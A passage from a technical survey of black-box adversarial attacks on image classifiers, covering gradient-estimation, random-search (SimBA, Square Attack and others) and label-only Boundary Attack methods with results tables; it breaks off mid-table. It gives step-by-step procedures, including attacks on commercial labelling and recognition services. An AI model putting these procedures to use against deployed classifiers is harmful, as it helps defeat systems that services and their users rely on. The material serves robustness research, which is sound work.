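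Real attacks need many more queries than the table suggests, because the gradient changes direction as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and re-estimate the gradient as they go. The useful parts of the steps point in roughly the same direction, so their combined length grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the remaining parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so theirs grows only as √T. With a steady gradient and 100 probes per step, the cosine between the total perturbation and the gradient rises from 0.019 after one step to about 0.19 after 100 steps. The perturbation then needs to be only 5.3 times as long as r, compared with 223 times for blind noise that succeeds once in 100 draws.

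*Prior Convictions* tests how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. Ilyas and colleagues took the signs of the true gradient for a random 20% of the pixel values and set the rest at random, so about 60% of the signs were right. A single step of ε = 0.05 in that direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. An estimate from 100 probes is far less accurate, with only about 50.6% of the signs right if the gradient's entries look like random Gaussian values.

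### Gaussian, uniform and sign probes

An attacker who uses sign probes changes every pixel value by exactly +h or −h. This method is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It can be compared with Gaussian probes by the average squared length of the estimate from one probe, D × u. That squared length is D² times the squared length of u. For sign probes, the squared length of u is always n, and D² averages ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, so the average is n‖g‖².

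Gaussian probes vary in length, and the longer ones tend to have steeper slopes. Let z be the component of u along the gradient. Then D² = z²‖g‖², and the squared length of u is z² plus the squares of n − 1 other components. The average of z⁴ is 3 and that of z² is 1, so the average squared length of the estimate is (3 + n − 1)‖g‖² = (n + 2)‖g‖². The variance is this average minus ‖g‖². Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, derive the same two values. The same calculation for uniform pixel changes gives a result in between.

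| Probe | Variance of one estimate, divided by ‖g‖² | Excess over the lowest at n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | n − 1 | none |
| Uniform on a sphere of radius √n | n − 1 | none |
| Uniform for each pixel value | n − 0.2 | 0.03% |
| Gaussian | n + 1 | 0.07% |

Averaging m probes divides all these variances by m, so on CIFAR-10 about one extra probe for every 1,500 offsets the higher variance of Gaussian probes. The difference is even smaller for larger images.

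Zeroth-order optimisation uses only function values. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Ma and Huang (2025) prove that, in the limit of very small probes, no distribution can do better than n − 1 if its probes have the same average squared size in every direction. Such a distribution achieves n − 1 if every draw has the same length, as with sign and sphere probes, or if the slope D has the same absolute value in every draw. The paper's "uniform" probes are drawn uniformly from a sphere. Gaussian probes do worse, but the table shows that the difference is negligible at image sizes.

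Probes that change one randomly chosen pixel value also have a fixed length, so they also reach the minimum average variance. But if the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values, most of these probes barely change the classifier's output, while a few change it a lot. Two kinds of probe with the same average variance can therefore behave differently when the number of queries is small.

Probes whose slopes all have the same absolute value are harder to draw because the attacker has to know the gradient. Ma and Huang use half of the probes to make a rough estimate of the gradient and align the other half with it. The aligned probes estimated sparse gradients better on functions of 16 variables and worked better when fine-tuning a language model. The paper doesn't test them on image attacks, where a first estimate with a cosine of 0.019 would be a poor guide.

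Farzin and colleagues remove the random variance by using a fixed set of directions balanced around the sphere. The smallest suitable set has n + 1 directions and needs two queries per direction. For Inception-v3, each gradient takes 536,408 queries, so an attacker limited to 10,000 queries cannot use the method.

In most measurements, the number of probes matters more than their distribution. Li, Ying and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with gradient estimates and found almost identical errors for Gaussian and sign probes, while adding probes steadily reduced the errors. Attack success rates differ more. When Cheng and colleagues tested attacks on defended classifiers, NES succeeded more often than SPSA against all three defences: 47.3% against 40.0% with JPEG compression, 23.2% against 9.6% with random alterations and 48.0% against 46.0% with a denoiser. A variance difference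 of less than 0.1% can't explain gaps of this size, so other settings of the two attacks are a likelier cause.

### Reusing earlier estimates and neighbouring pixels

*Prior Convictions* compares NES with least squares, a standard optimal method, to argue that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. The paper's numerical bound is too loose to show much. For 100 queries, it allows a difference of 1.25 times the squared gradient length, although the difference can't exceed the squared length itself. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a few random probes in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, which leaves little overlap for least squares to correct.

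To do better, the attacker needs advance knowledge of the gradient, known as a prior. Ilyas and colleagues use two priors. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. In their tests, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so discarding the old estimate wastes most of the queries used to make it.

The bandit method, named after a family of algorithms that learn from the result of each action, keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. In each step, it draws a random change u, compares the classifier's scores when the image is moved along v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant, and shifts v towards the better direction. It then moves the image along v. Each step uses two queries, compared with 100 probes per step for NES under the same maximum change.

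The second prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The attacker can therefore divide the image into tiles of 6 by 6 pixels and estimate one value per tile and colour. For Inception-v3, this reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500. The same number of probes then captures 36 times as large a share of the part of the gradient that is constant within each tile for each colour. Tiling helps if that part makes up more than about 3% of the squared gradient. Low-frequency noise can help a blind attacker for the same reason.

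The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, earlier estimates only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, earlier estimates and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that NES could solve, the bandit method, which reuses earlier estimates, needed 30% fewer queries than NES, and 59% fewer with tiles. The third column doesn't show the reduction from reusing estimates because the bandit method also solved harder images, which raised its average. On VGG-16 under an l2 limit, however, the bandit method with tiles failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. The researchers had tuned the settings on Inception-v3 and didn't adjust them for VGG-16.

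### Using the gradient of a surrogate model

As in the biased boundary walk, the attacker can also use the gradient of a surrogate classifier. Its direction v costs no queries but may differ from that of the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues draw probes of the form

u = √λ × v + √(1 − λ) × w,

where w is a random direction at right angles to v, and v and w both have length 1. The weight λ sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. At λ = 1/n, the probes are ordinary sphere probes.

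The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. With 50 probes on an Inception-v3 input, the formula gives the surrogate no weight if α is below 0.002. If α is above 0.019, it uses only the surrogate's gradient, because even a very poor surrogate can be better than 50 random probes.

The attacker can estimate α with few queries by dividing the slope along v by the gradient's length. One query gives the slope. To estimate the length, the attack measures the slopes along ten random directions of length 1. The squares of these slopes average ‖g‖²/n, so multiplying their average by n and taking the square root gives the length, typically to within about 22%, even though ten probes provide almost no information about the gradient's direction. The attack repeats this length measurement only every ten steps.

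The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The l2 limit was 16.4 for Inception-v3, and the query limit was 10,000. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5%, 1,718 | 98.7%, 1,081 | 98.4%, 969 |
| One-sided sphere probes | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
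| The same with tiles | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Bandit with earlier estimates and tiles | 97.2%, 874 | 94.9%, 278 | 96.8%, 512 |
| Sphere probes with surrogate | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Sphere probes with surrogate and tiles | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

Attacks using one-sided sphere probes needed 24% to 31% fewer queries than NES. This fits the argument that one-sided differences use a query budget more efficiently, although the attacks may also differ in other settings. Adding the surrogate cut the number of queries by a further 43% on Inception-v3 and 61% on ResNet-50, which has the same basic design as the surrogate. The surrogate helped most at the start of an attack, and its gradient agreed less with the target's as the attack went on.

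These savings may not carry over to a commercial service, because the surrogate and the targets were all ImageNet classifiers with the same classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that knowing the target's training data or its number of classes inflates the measured success of attacks transferred from one model to another. An attacker who knows neither will probably have a surrogate with a lower α and have to rely more on random probes.

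## Random search that keeps only improvements

In random search, the attacker makes a random change to the current image, queries the changed image and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another. Every query therefore tests a candidate step, whereas an attacker who estimates gradients spends most queries on small probes and then discards them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) traces random search to Rastrigin, who introduced it in 1963.

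Keeping only the changes that help takes far fewer queries than blind sampling. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has boundary distance r = 0.2 and the attacker is allowed a perturbation of length 2.8, the length of Gaussian noise at s = 0.05. Blind sampling needs 31,600 queries on average. If the attacker instead proposes changes of length 0.55 in random directions, each moves the image by about 0.55/√3,072 = 0.01, either towards the boundary or away from it. The attacker uses the score to tell which, and keeps the half that move the image closer. These gain 0.008 on average, so after 50 queries the 25 accepted changes have moved the image 0.2 towards the boundary, enough to reach it if it is flat. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the total length of the accepted changes is only 0.55 × √25, or about 2.8.

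A blind draw has to cover the whole distance of 0.2 at once, which is a four-standard-deviation event. Random search covers it in small steps, each with an even chance of success. For other sizes, the same calculation gives about π × (r/s)² queries, so random search is a little slower in this idealised case than two-sided gradient estimation, which takes 2 × (r/s)². In practice, random search has the advantage that the attacker only needs to know which of two scores is lower, and the proposals can be large enough that rounding doesn't hide their effect.

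### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in an attack called SimBA. The attacker starts with a set of orthonormal directions, called a basis. Each step picks an unused direction q at random and adds d × q to the image, where d is a fixed step size. If the probability of the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting d × q instead, and moves on to another direction if that fails too. Because the second query is often unnecessary, a step takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

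The orthonormal basis makes the length of the perturbation easy to calculate. After T accepted steps, the perturbation is

δ = d × (±q₁ ± q₂ … ± q_T).

The perturbation's squared length is the sum of T terms equal to d² and cross terms such as 2d² × (q₁ · q₂), which are zero because the directions are at right angles. The l2 norm is therefore exactly d√T.

With d = 0.2, the value in the paper's experiments, the perturbation has length 2 after 100 accepted steps and length 5 after 625. Halving d allows four times as many steps within the same length. Each step then gains about half as much, so the total gain doubles while the number of queries quadruples.

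Guo and colleagues tried two bases. In the pixel basis, each step changes one colour of one pixel by 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels. In the cosine basis, each step adds a faint low-frequency wave to the whole image. On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions but only 73% of the pixel directions. If the probability changed linearly, one of the two would always lower it. For the other 27% of pixel directions, the linear effect is probably so weak that curvature outweighs it.

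The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

| Goal and basis | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| Untargeted, cosine waves | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| Targeted, pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| Targeted, cosine waves | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

The cosine basis lowers the median number of queries in both cases, but for some images low frequencies can't produce an adversarial example within the budget. In the targeted attack, a few images need so many queries that the average is higher than with the pixel basis. Low frequencies gave no advantage in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which took 353 queries on average with the cosine basis and 322 with the pixel basis. This fits the finding of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that boundary distances vary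 less with frequency on CIFAR-10.

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's image-labelling service. Because the service returned only its top labels, they aimed to remove the original top three, and at each step they tried to lower the highest score among those three. Within 5,000 queries per image, which then cost $7.50, they succeeded on about 70% of 50 images. A label-only attack with low-frequency noise succeeded on 25%. The service labelled one perturbed photograph of camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun", both with a score of 94%.

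SimBA's main weakness is that it never revises a step. A change that helped early on may be useless later, but it still counts toward the limit on the perturbation's length. With an l2 limit of 5 and d = 0.2, the search ends after 625 accepted steps, however many queries remain. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate levelled off for this reason.

### Square Attack, step by step

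Square Attack avoids the problem by using the full allowance from the start and overwriting parts of the perturbation later. In the version for a maximum change ε, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and add it to the original pixel values.
2. Choose a square of the current size at a random position inside the image.
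3. Draw one random sign for each colour channel, three in all. Inside the square, replace the old perturbation with +ε or −ε accordingly.
4. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and query the image.
5. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old one. Stop when the margin drops below zero.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each square covers a share p of the image. In the ImageNet experiments, p starts at 5%, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, which brings the squares down to 3 by 3 pixels. This lets the attacker find a rough pattern quickly with large squares and then refine it with small ones.

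Throughout the search, every pixel value differs from the original by exactly ε, as with sign noise, except where it is clipped at black or white. The search therefore changes only the signs, and at ε = 0.05 the l2 norm of the perturbation stays at about 19 from the first query to the last.

### Why squares suit convolutional networks

A convolutional network's first layer slides small filters across the image. A 3 by 3 filter computes a weighted sum of the values of nine neighbouring pixels. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but the filter's output can change most when all nine pixels change.

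Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 by 6 square, 14 inside a 4 by 9 rectangle and 10 inside a 3 by 12 rectangle. If the 36 pixels are scattered so that none touch, the filter doesn't fit anywhere inside the changed area. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, among shapes built from axis-aligned rectangles, those closest to a square contain the most filter positions.

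This argument concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so it motivates using squares but doesn't prove that they are best. The attack also succeeded on every image for three networks whose filters have gaps between their inputs, taking an average of 48 to 86 queries on each network.

A second argument supports giving all the pixels in a square the same sign within each colour channel. If the gradient is the same at all 100 pixels of a 10 by 10 square and each change has an effect of 1 unit, changing them all in the same direction gives a total effect of 100 units. With independent signs, most of the effects cancel, leaving an average of about 8 units in either direction. As with low-frequency noise, the attacker benefits from changing pixels together where the classifier's weights probably agree. Real gradients vary within a square, so the true gain is smaller.

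### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. Let g be the score that the attacker wants to lower. The theorem has four conditions:

- The score is smooth: when the image moves a distance t, the gradient changes by at most L × t, for some constant L.
- The attacker may move anywhere, with no limit ε and no clipping.
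- The proposed changes average zero.
- For a step size γ/√T, the average squared length of a proposal is at most A times the squared step size. Its average absolute movement along any direction of length 1 is at least B times the step size, where A and B are positive constants.

Then, over T steps, the smallest expected length of the gradient is at most

2/(γB√T) × (expected total fall in g + γ²AL/2).

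The proof relies on the attacker rejecting any proposal that raises the score. The expected fall in the score in one step is therefore at least half the average absolute change that would occur if the score were linear, minus a penalty for curvature. The score can't keep falling forever, so over many small steps the gradient must become small at some point. The bound on the gradient shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

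The theorem gives some support for random search in general, but little information about how many queries the actual attack needs. A small gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the search may have reached a local minimum where the classifier is still right. The theorem also omits the maximum change that defines the attack, and it assumes smoothness, which many common networks lack. Squares with one sign per channel violate the condition on B. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a 2 by 2 square with a single sign has no first-order effect on the score, wherever the attacker puts it. Squares with independent signs satisfy the condition but work less well in practice.

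### What the ablation shows about the distribution

In an ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested ten variants of Square Attack on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All ten succeeded on every image that the classifier had got right, so their query counts are comparable.

| Changed pixels | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
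|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Independent | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
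| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every variant uses the same maximum change, objective and keep-or-reject rule, yet the averages differ by a factor of more than five. Grouping the changed pixels into a square cuts the average from 401 to 153, and giving them a common sign per channel cuts it further to 73. For scattered pixels, sharing a sign only reduces the average from 401 to 339, so a shared sign helps mainly when the pixels are neighbours. This is strong evidence that, in random search too, the attacker should consider which pixels change together before considering the distribution of each pixel's change.

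The start affects the median number of queries proportionally more than the average. Replacing a uniform random start with vertical stripes reduces the average from 91 to 73 and the median from 26 to 11, since with a good start the attack can succeed on easy images almost immediately. These differences are larger than the chance variation between runs. Over ten repetitions of the final attack, the average was 72 with a standard deviation of 2.

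The l2 version of Square Attack has been tested with both Gaussian and random-sign starting noise. In each step, the attacker erases the perturbation in one square window and strengthens it in another, keeping the total length at the limit. With an l2 limit of 5, the Gaussian start took an average of 696 queries (median 189) and failed on 0.4% of images, while the sign start took 660 (median 187) and failed on 0.8%. The Gaussian start's four extra successes per 1,000 images would explain the whole gap in the averages if each took about 9,000 queries, so the two starts were practically equal. A start made of patterned tiles was slightly better, with an average of 616. Using independent signs within both the tiles and the later updates raised the average to 1,050.

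### Learned and adaptive distributions

The square sizes in these experiments follow a hand-tuned schedule. For CIFAR-10, the default schedule starts with squares covering 30% of the image, or 18 by 18 pixels. AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests that includes Square Attack, starts with 80%, or 29 by 29.

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces the schedule with a small neural network, which sets the size of the next square from the number of queries so far and a running average of how often recent proposals succeeded. The attack can then switch to smaller squares when few recent proposals have succeeded. A second network sets the probabilities of the eight possible sign combinations for the three colours. The position of the square remains uniformly random.

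They trained both networks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using its gradients, then used them to attack other classifiers without access to gradients. The learned version lowered robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack, by up to 5.6% more than the hand-tuned schedules on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and by up to 20% more than the original schedule on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These figures are best cases. The gains come from the distribution alone, because the objective and the acceptance rule didn't change.

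#### Areas that follow the picture

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) fits the areas it changes to the image by using superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attacker starts by adding +ε everywhere, then picks a superpixel and a colour channel at random, flips the sign of the change there and keeps the flip unless it makes the margin worse for the attacker. After trying every superpixel, the attacker divides the image again, raising the maximum number of superpixels about fourfold.

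They tested 19 ImageNet classifiers, most of them adversarially trained, on 5,000 images with ε = 4/255. After 1,000 iterations, Superpixel Attack's success rate was on average 2.10 percentage points above that of the best of four earlier attacks, including Square Attack. After 100 iterations, the lead was 1.65 points. On an ordinary ResNet-50, however, it was about 2.5 points behind the best competitor after 100 iterations and only took the lead later. (These rates also count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.)

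The comparison changes both the areas and the search rule, so superpixels may not account for the whole gain. A separate test on one classifier kept the search rule fixed and varied the areas. Compact areas with little colour variation gave the highest success rates, which suggests that the choice of areas explains at least part of the gain.

#### Visible strokes

An attack can also restrict the distribution to simple shapes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin coloured rectangles over the image. For each stroke it adds, the attacker tries 25 with random positions, angles and colours, and keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability most. Once the strokes cover about 1% or 2% of the image, the attacker removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, keeping any improvement. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 2% is about 21 non-overlapping strokes of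 24 by 2 pixels.

In reruns on ResNet-50 with 500 images and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE at the 2% setting succeeded on 98.4% of images and averaged 796 queries, counting each failure as 10,000. Patch-RS, which uses random search to optimise a single patch, succeeded on 92.4% and averaged 1,557 queries. The perturbation sizes are not exactly comparable because STROKE applies its coverage threshold to the batch average, so its strokes may cover more than 2% of some images.

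The ablations keep the objective fixed, so the differences come from the shapes and the search:

| Change | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| White strokes → random colours (24 × 2) | 95.2% → 98.4% | 1,125 → 796 |
| Blocks of 6 × 6 → strokes of 18 × 2 | 93.0% → 99.4% | 1,485 → 799 |

Replacing old strokes helped most when little area was available, raising the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting. Long, thin strokes worked better than square blocks here, whereas squares worked better than other rectangles in Square Attack. These results are compatible because STROKE overwrites pixels completely but is limited to a small area, while Square Attack makes limited changes to the whole image. The best shape also depends on the classifier: on a vision transformer, ellipses needed about 720 to 760 queries, compared with 1,067 for strokes.

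#### Reinforcement learning and noise filters

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) use it to decide where to put noise. Their attack, RLAB, divides an image into 2-by-2-pixel patches and measures how much the true class's probability changes when it adds or removes a distortion in each patch. A network, trained beforehand on other images, then decides how many of the most sensitive patches to distort and how many earlier distortions to remove. The reward is the shift in probability towards other classes divided by the increase in l2 norm.

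The user can choose the type of distortion. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, all four types succeeded every time:

| Distortion | Reported average queries | Average l2 norm | Largest l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Gaussian blur | 201 | 5.33 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Dead pixels | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

Gaussian noise needed fewer queries than blur or brightness changes and produced smaller perturbations. Dead pixels took the fewest queries but made the perturbations more than five times as large. The study didn't test uniform noise, so it can't show whether Gaussian noise has any advantage over other independent noise.

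The query counts also appear to omit the sensitivity measurements. A 224 by 224 image has 12,544 patches of this size, and measuring each one separately requires its own classifier output. Sarkar and colleagues call these measurements inexpensive because a graphics processor can run them in parallel, but a commercial service would charge for every image. RLAB's counts are therefore not comparable with those of SimBA or Square Attack. The paper also lists 401 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50, but this is the average for the weakest variant in that attack's ablation, not for the finished attack.

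RIBA, an attack by Krone and colleagues, adjusts a normal distribution for each image with the help of a small network. It keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for every pixel value, and adjusting them needs no extra queries. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
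|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81%, 233, 116 | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 147, 67 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |
| RIBA | 100%, 107, 50 | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 100%, 311, 79 |

RIBA was clearly better on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet neither it nor Square Attack was consistently better. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median query count, but RIBA did better on the hardest 5% of images, averaging 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779. Krone and colleagues suggest that the striped start suits convolutional networks better than transformers, which would explain Square Attack's higher median on the transformer.

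### Gains from a better objective

One of RIBA's largest gains comes from using the difference between two log probabilities as the reward. In tests on 200 CIFAR-10 images, the attack took 107 queries on average with this reward and 579 without the logarithm. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 and "dog" 0.0001. A perturbation that doubles the probability of "dog" changes the ordinary margin by only about 0.0001, but it changes the log difference by 0.69, so the network can learn from it. The spread of the distribution also mattered. With the usual setting, which pushes the algorithm towards much narrower bell curves, the average was 306 queries. The two improvement factors can't be multiplied to estimate a combined gain, because each test changed only one setting of the finished attack.

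Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, change the attack's objective but keep its sampling distribution, which isolates the effect of the objective. SimBA lowers the probability of the true class regardless of which wrong class gains. If the true class is "cat", one accepted change may favour "dog" and the next "fox", so it can take a long time for any wrong class to overtake "cat". Tariolle and Yger run the attack normally for a few iterations, find the wrong class with the highest probability, and then try to raise that class's probability until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

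The experiments covered three attacks on five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images and ε = 8/255. Each attack ran untargeted, with the new rule, and targeted from the start at the class the untargeted attack eventually reached, for a total of 4,500 runs. On ResNet-50, the new rule raised SimBA's success rate within 10,000 iterations from 43% to 70%. (One SimBA iteration can use two queries.) The rule also raised the success rate from 81% to 94% for a version of Square Attack that, like SimBA, only lowers the true class's probability. It did not help the bandit method, which estimates gradients.

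Choosing a sensible target class is essential, as SimBA's success rate fell to 14% with a random target. Targeting the class ranked second on the original image worked almost as well as targeting the class that led after a few iterations, with success rates of 79% and 80% in a test with 15,000 iterations. On two adversarially trained classifiers, the method of choosing the target made no significant difference, because nearly every image was either very easy to attack or too hard for the attack to succeed.

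Square Attack normally uses the margin, which already compares the true class with its strongest rival in every query. With a budget of 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, the results were:

| Objective for Square Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lower the true class's probability | 85.0% |
| The same, then switch to the leading wrong class | 98.0% |
| Margin | 98.7% |
| Margin, then switch to the leading wrong class | 98.7% |

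So the new rule mostly fixes a weak objective. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a related rule that picks the highest-scoring wrong class again at every query. It adapts six searches, including SimBA and Square Attack.

The margin isn't the best objective for every attack. In targeted attacks with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that successive changes to the image then cancel each other. They raise the target's log probability instead.

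Tariolle and Yger argue that their rule is still useful when the attacker can't see the logits from which the margin is usually computed. However, an attacker who sees ordinary softmax probabilities can recover the difference between two logits by subtracting the logarithms of their probabilities. RIBA's log reward is this difference. The rule is therefore most useful when the service rounds small probabilities to zero or when the attack's code doesn't allow a different objective.

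## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Random search needs a score that rises or falls with each change to the image, but a label-only attacker sees no change in the output until a perturbation crosses the decision boundary.

A label is most informative when the attacker can't predict it. If half of the perturbations change the label, each returned label carries one bit. If only 0.003% do, as for the CIFAR-10 image at r = 0.2 with noise at s = 0.05, a returned label carries about 0.0005 bits on average. Label-only attacks therefore work close to the boundary, where small random steps land on either side about equally often. They start from a large perturbation that already produces a wrong label and shrink it.

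The attacker reaches the boundary by binary search along the line between the original image and the misclassified one. The attacker queries the midpoint, an equal mix of the two images, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

These attacks start from a misclassified image, so papers on them usually report the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries, often without a success rate.

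### The Boundary Attack

The best-known label-only attack comes from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It begins by drawing every pixel value uniformly from the full range until the classifier gives a wrong label. The result is pure static, which lies at least 16 from a typical CIFAR-10 image and at least 112 from a 224 by 224 colour photograph. For a targeted attack, the starting point is a picture of the target class. Each later step works as follows:

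1. Draw a Gaussian change for every pixel value, and scale the whole step to a set fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image, so that the step goes sideways and the distance stays the same.
3. Query the new image. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query again.
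4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, and otherwise return to the old one.

Without the projection and the inward move, almost every random step would lead away from the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random step one tenth as long as the current distance to the original gets closer to it only about 0.3% of the time, because the step is nearly at right angles to the direction of the original. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) proves that, at a fixed noise level and distance, this chance falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of input dimensions.

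The attack adjusts the sizes of its sideways and inward steps according to how often they succeed. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the sideways step if far fewer do, and lengthens it if half or more do. It adjusts the inward step in the same way. Near the boundary point closest to the original image, inward steps rarely succeed, so they shrink towards zero and the attack ends.

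The Boundary Attack uses uniform noise, which covers the whole range of valid images, to find any image that the classifier gets wrong. It uses Gaussian noise to choose a direction, because all directions are then equally likely. The length of the Gaussian noise does not matter because the attack rescales it. Neither choice seems critical. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares starting perturbations on ResNet-50. Gaussian noise had an average l2 norm of 49.4 and an average largest change of 0.363, compared with 49.7 and 0.315 for uniform noise.

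With enough queries, the Boundary Attack finds perturbations nearly as small as those from white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation had an l2 norm of about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, which would cost about $1,800 at Google's price and take 11 hours at its default rate limit. Most of those queries make only small improvements near the end. In one targeted example, a picture that started as a Dalmatian clearly showed the original cat after about 10,000 queries.

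Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. A few perturbations were as small as those for research classifiers, but most had a root-mean-square change of 0.03 to 0.1 per pixel value, enough to leave slightly noticeable noise in some pictures.

### Heavier-tailed steps

In *Black-Box Decision based Adversarial Attack with Symmetric α-stable Distribution*, Srinivasan, Kuruoglu and colleagues (2019) asked whether Gaussian noise is the right choice for the sideways steps. Their Lévy-Attack is the Boundary Attack with a symmetric α-stable distribution instead of a Gaussian in the first step of the list.

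A random value X that is symmetric around zero is α-stable if the average of cos(tX) equals exp(−|γt|^α) for every t. The scale γ sets the width of the distribution, and the stability parameter α, which is greater than 0 and at most 2, sets how heavy the tails are. "Stable" means that a sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, only wider. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. With γ = 1, a Cauchy value exceeds 10 in absolute value about 6% of the time, while a Gaussian value does so about once in 650 billion draws.

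For α below 2, the noise has infinite variance, so the central limit argument that its shape hardly matters at equal s no longer applies. Rescaling such a step to a fixed length makes it nearly sparse. In a Cauchy step before clipping, the largest change to a single pixel value accounts for about 60% of the squared length on average, compared with about 0.4% in a Gaussian step on a CIFAR-10 image. Lévy-Attack therefore compares steps that change all pixels a little with steps that change a few pixels a lot.

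The experiments used 1,000 test images per dataset and at most 5,000 steps per image. The MNIST classifier was adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while the CIFAR-10 classifier was an ordinary ResNet.

| α | MNIST, median l2 norm | MNIST, median largest change | MNIST, average steps | CIFAR-10, median l2 norm | CIFAR-10, median largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
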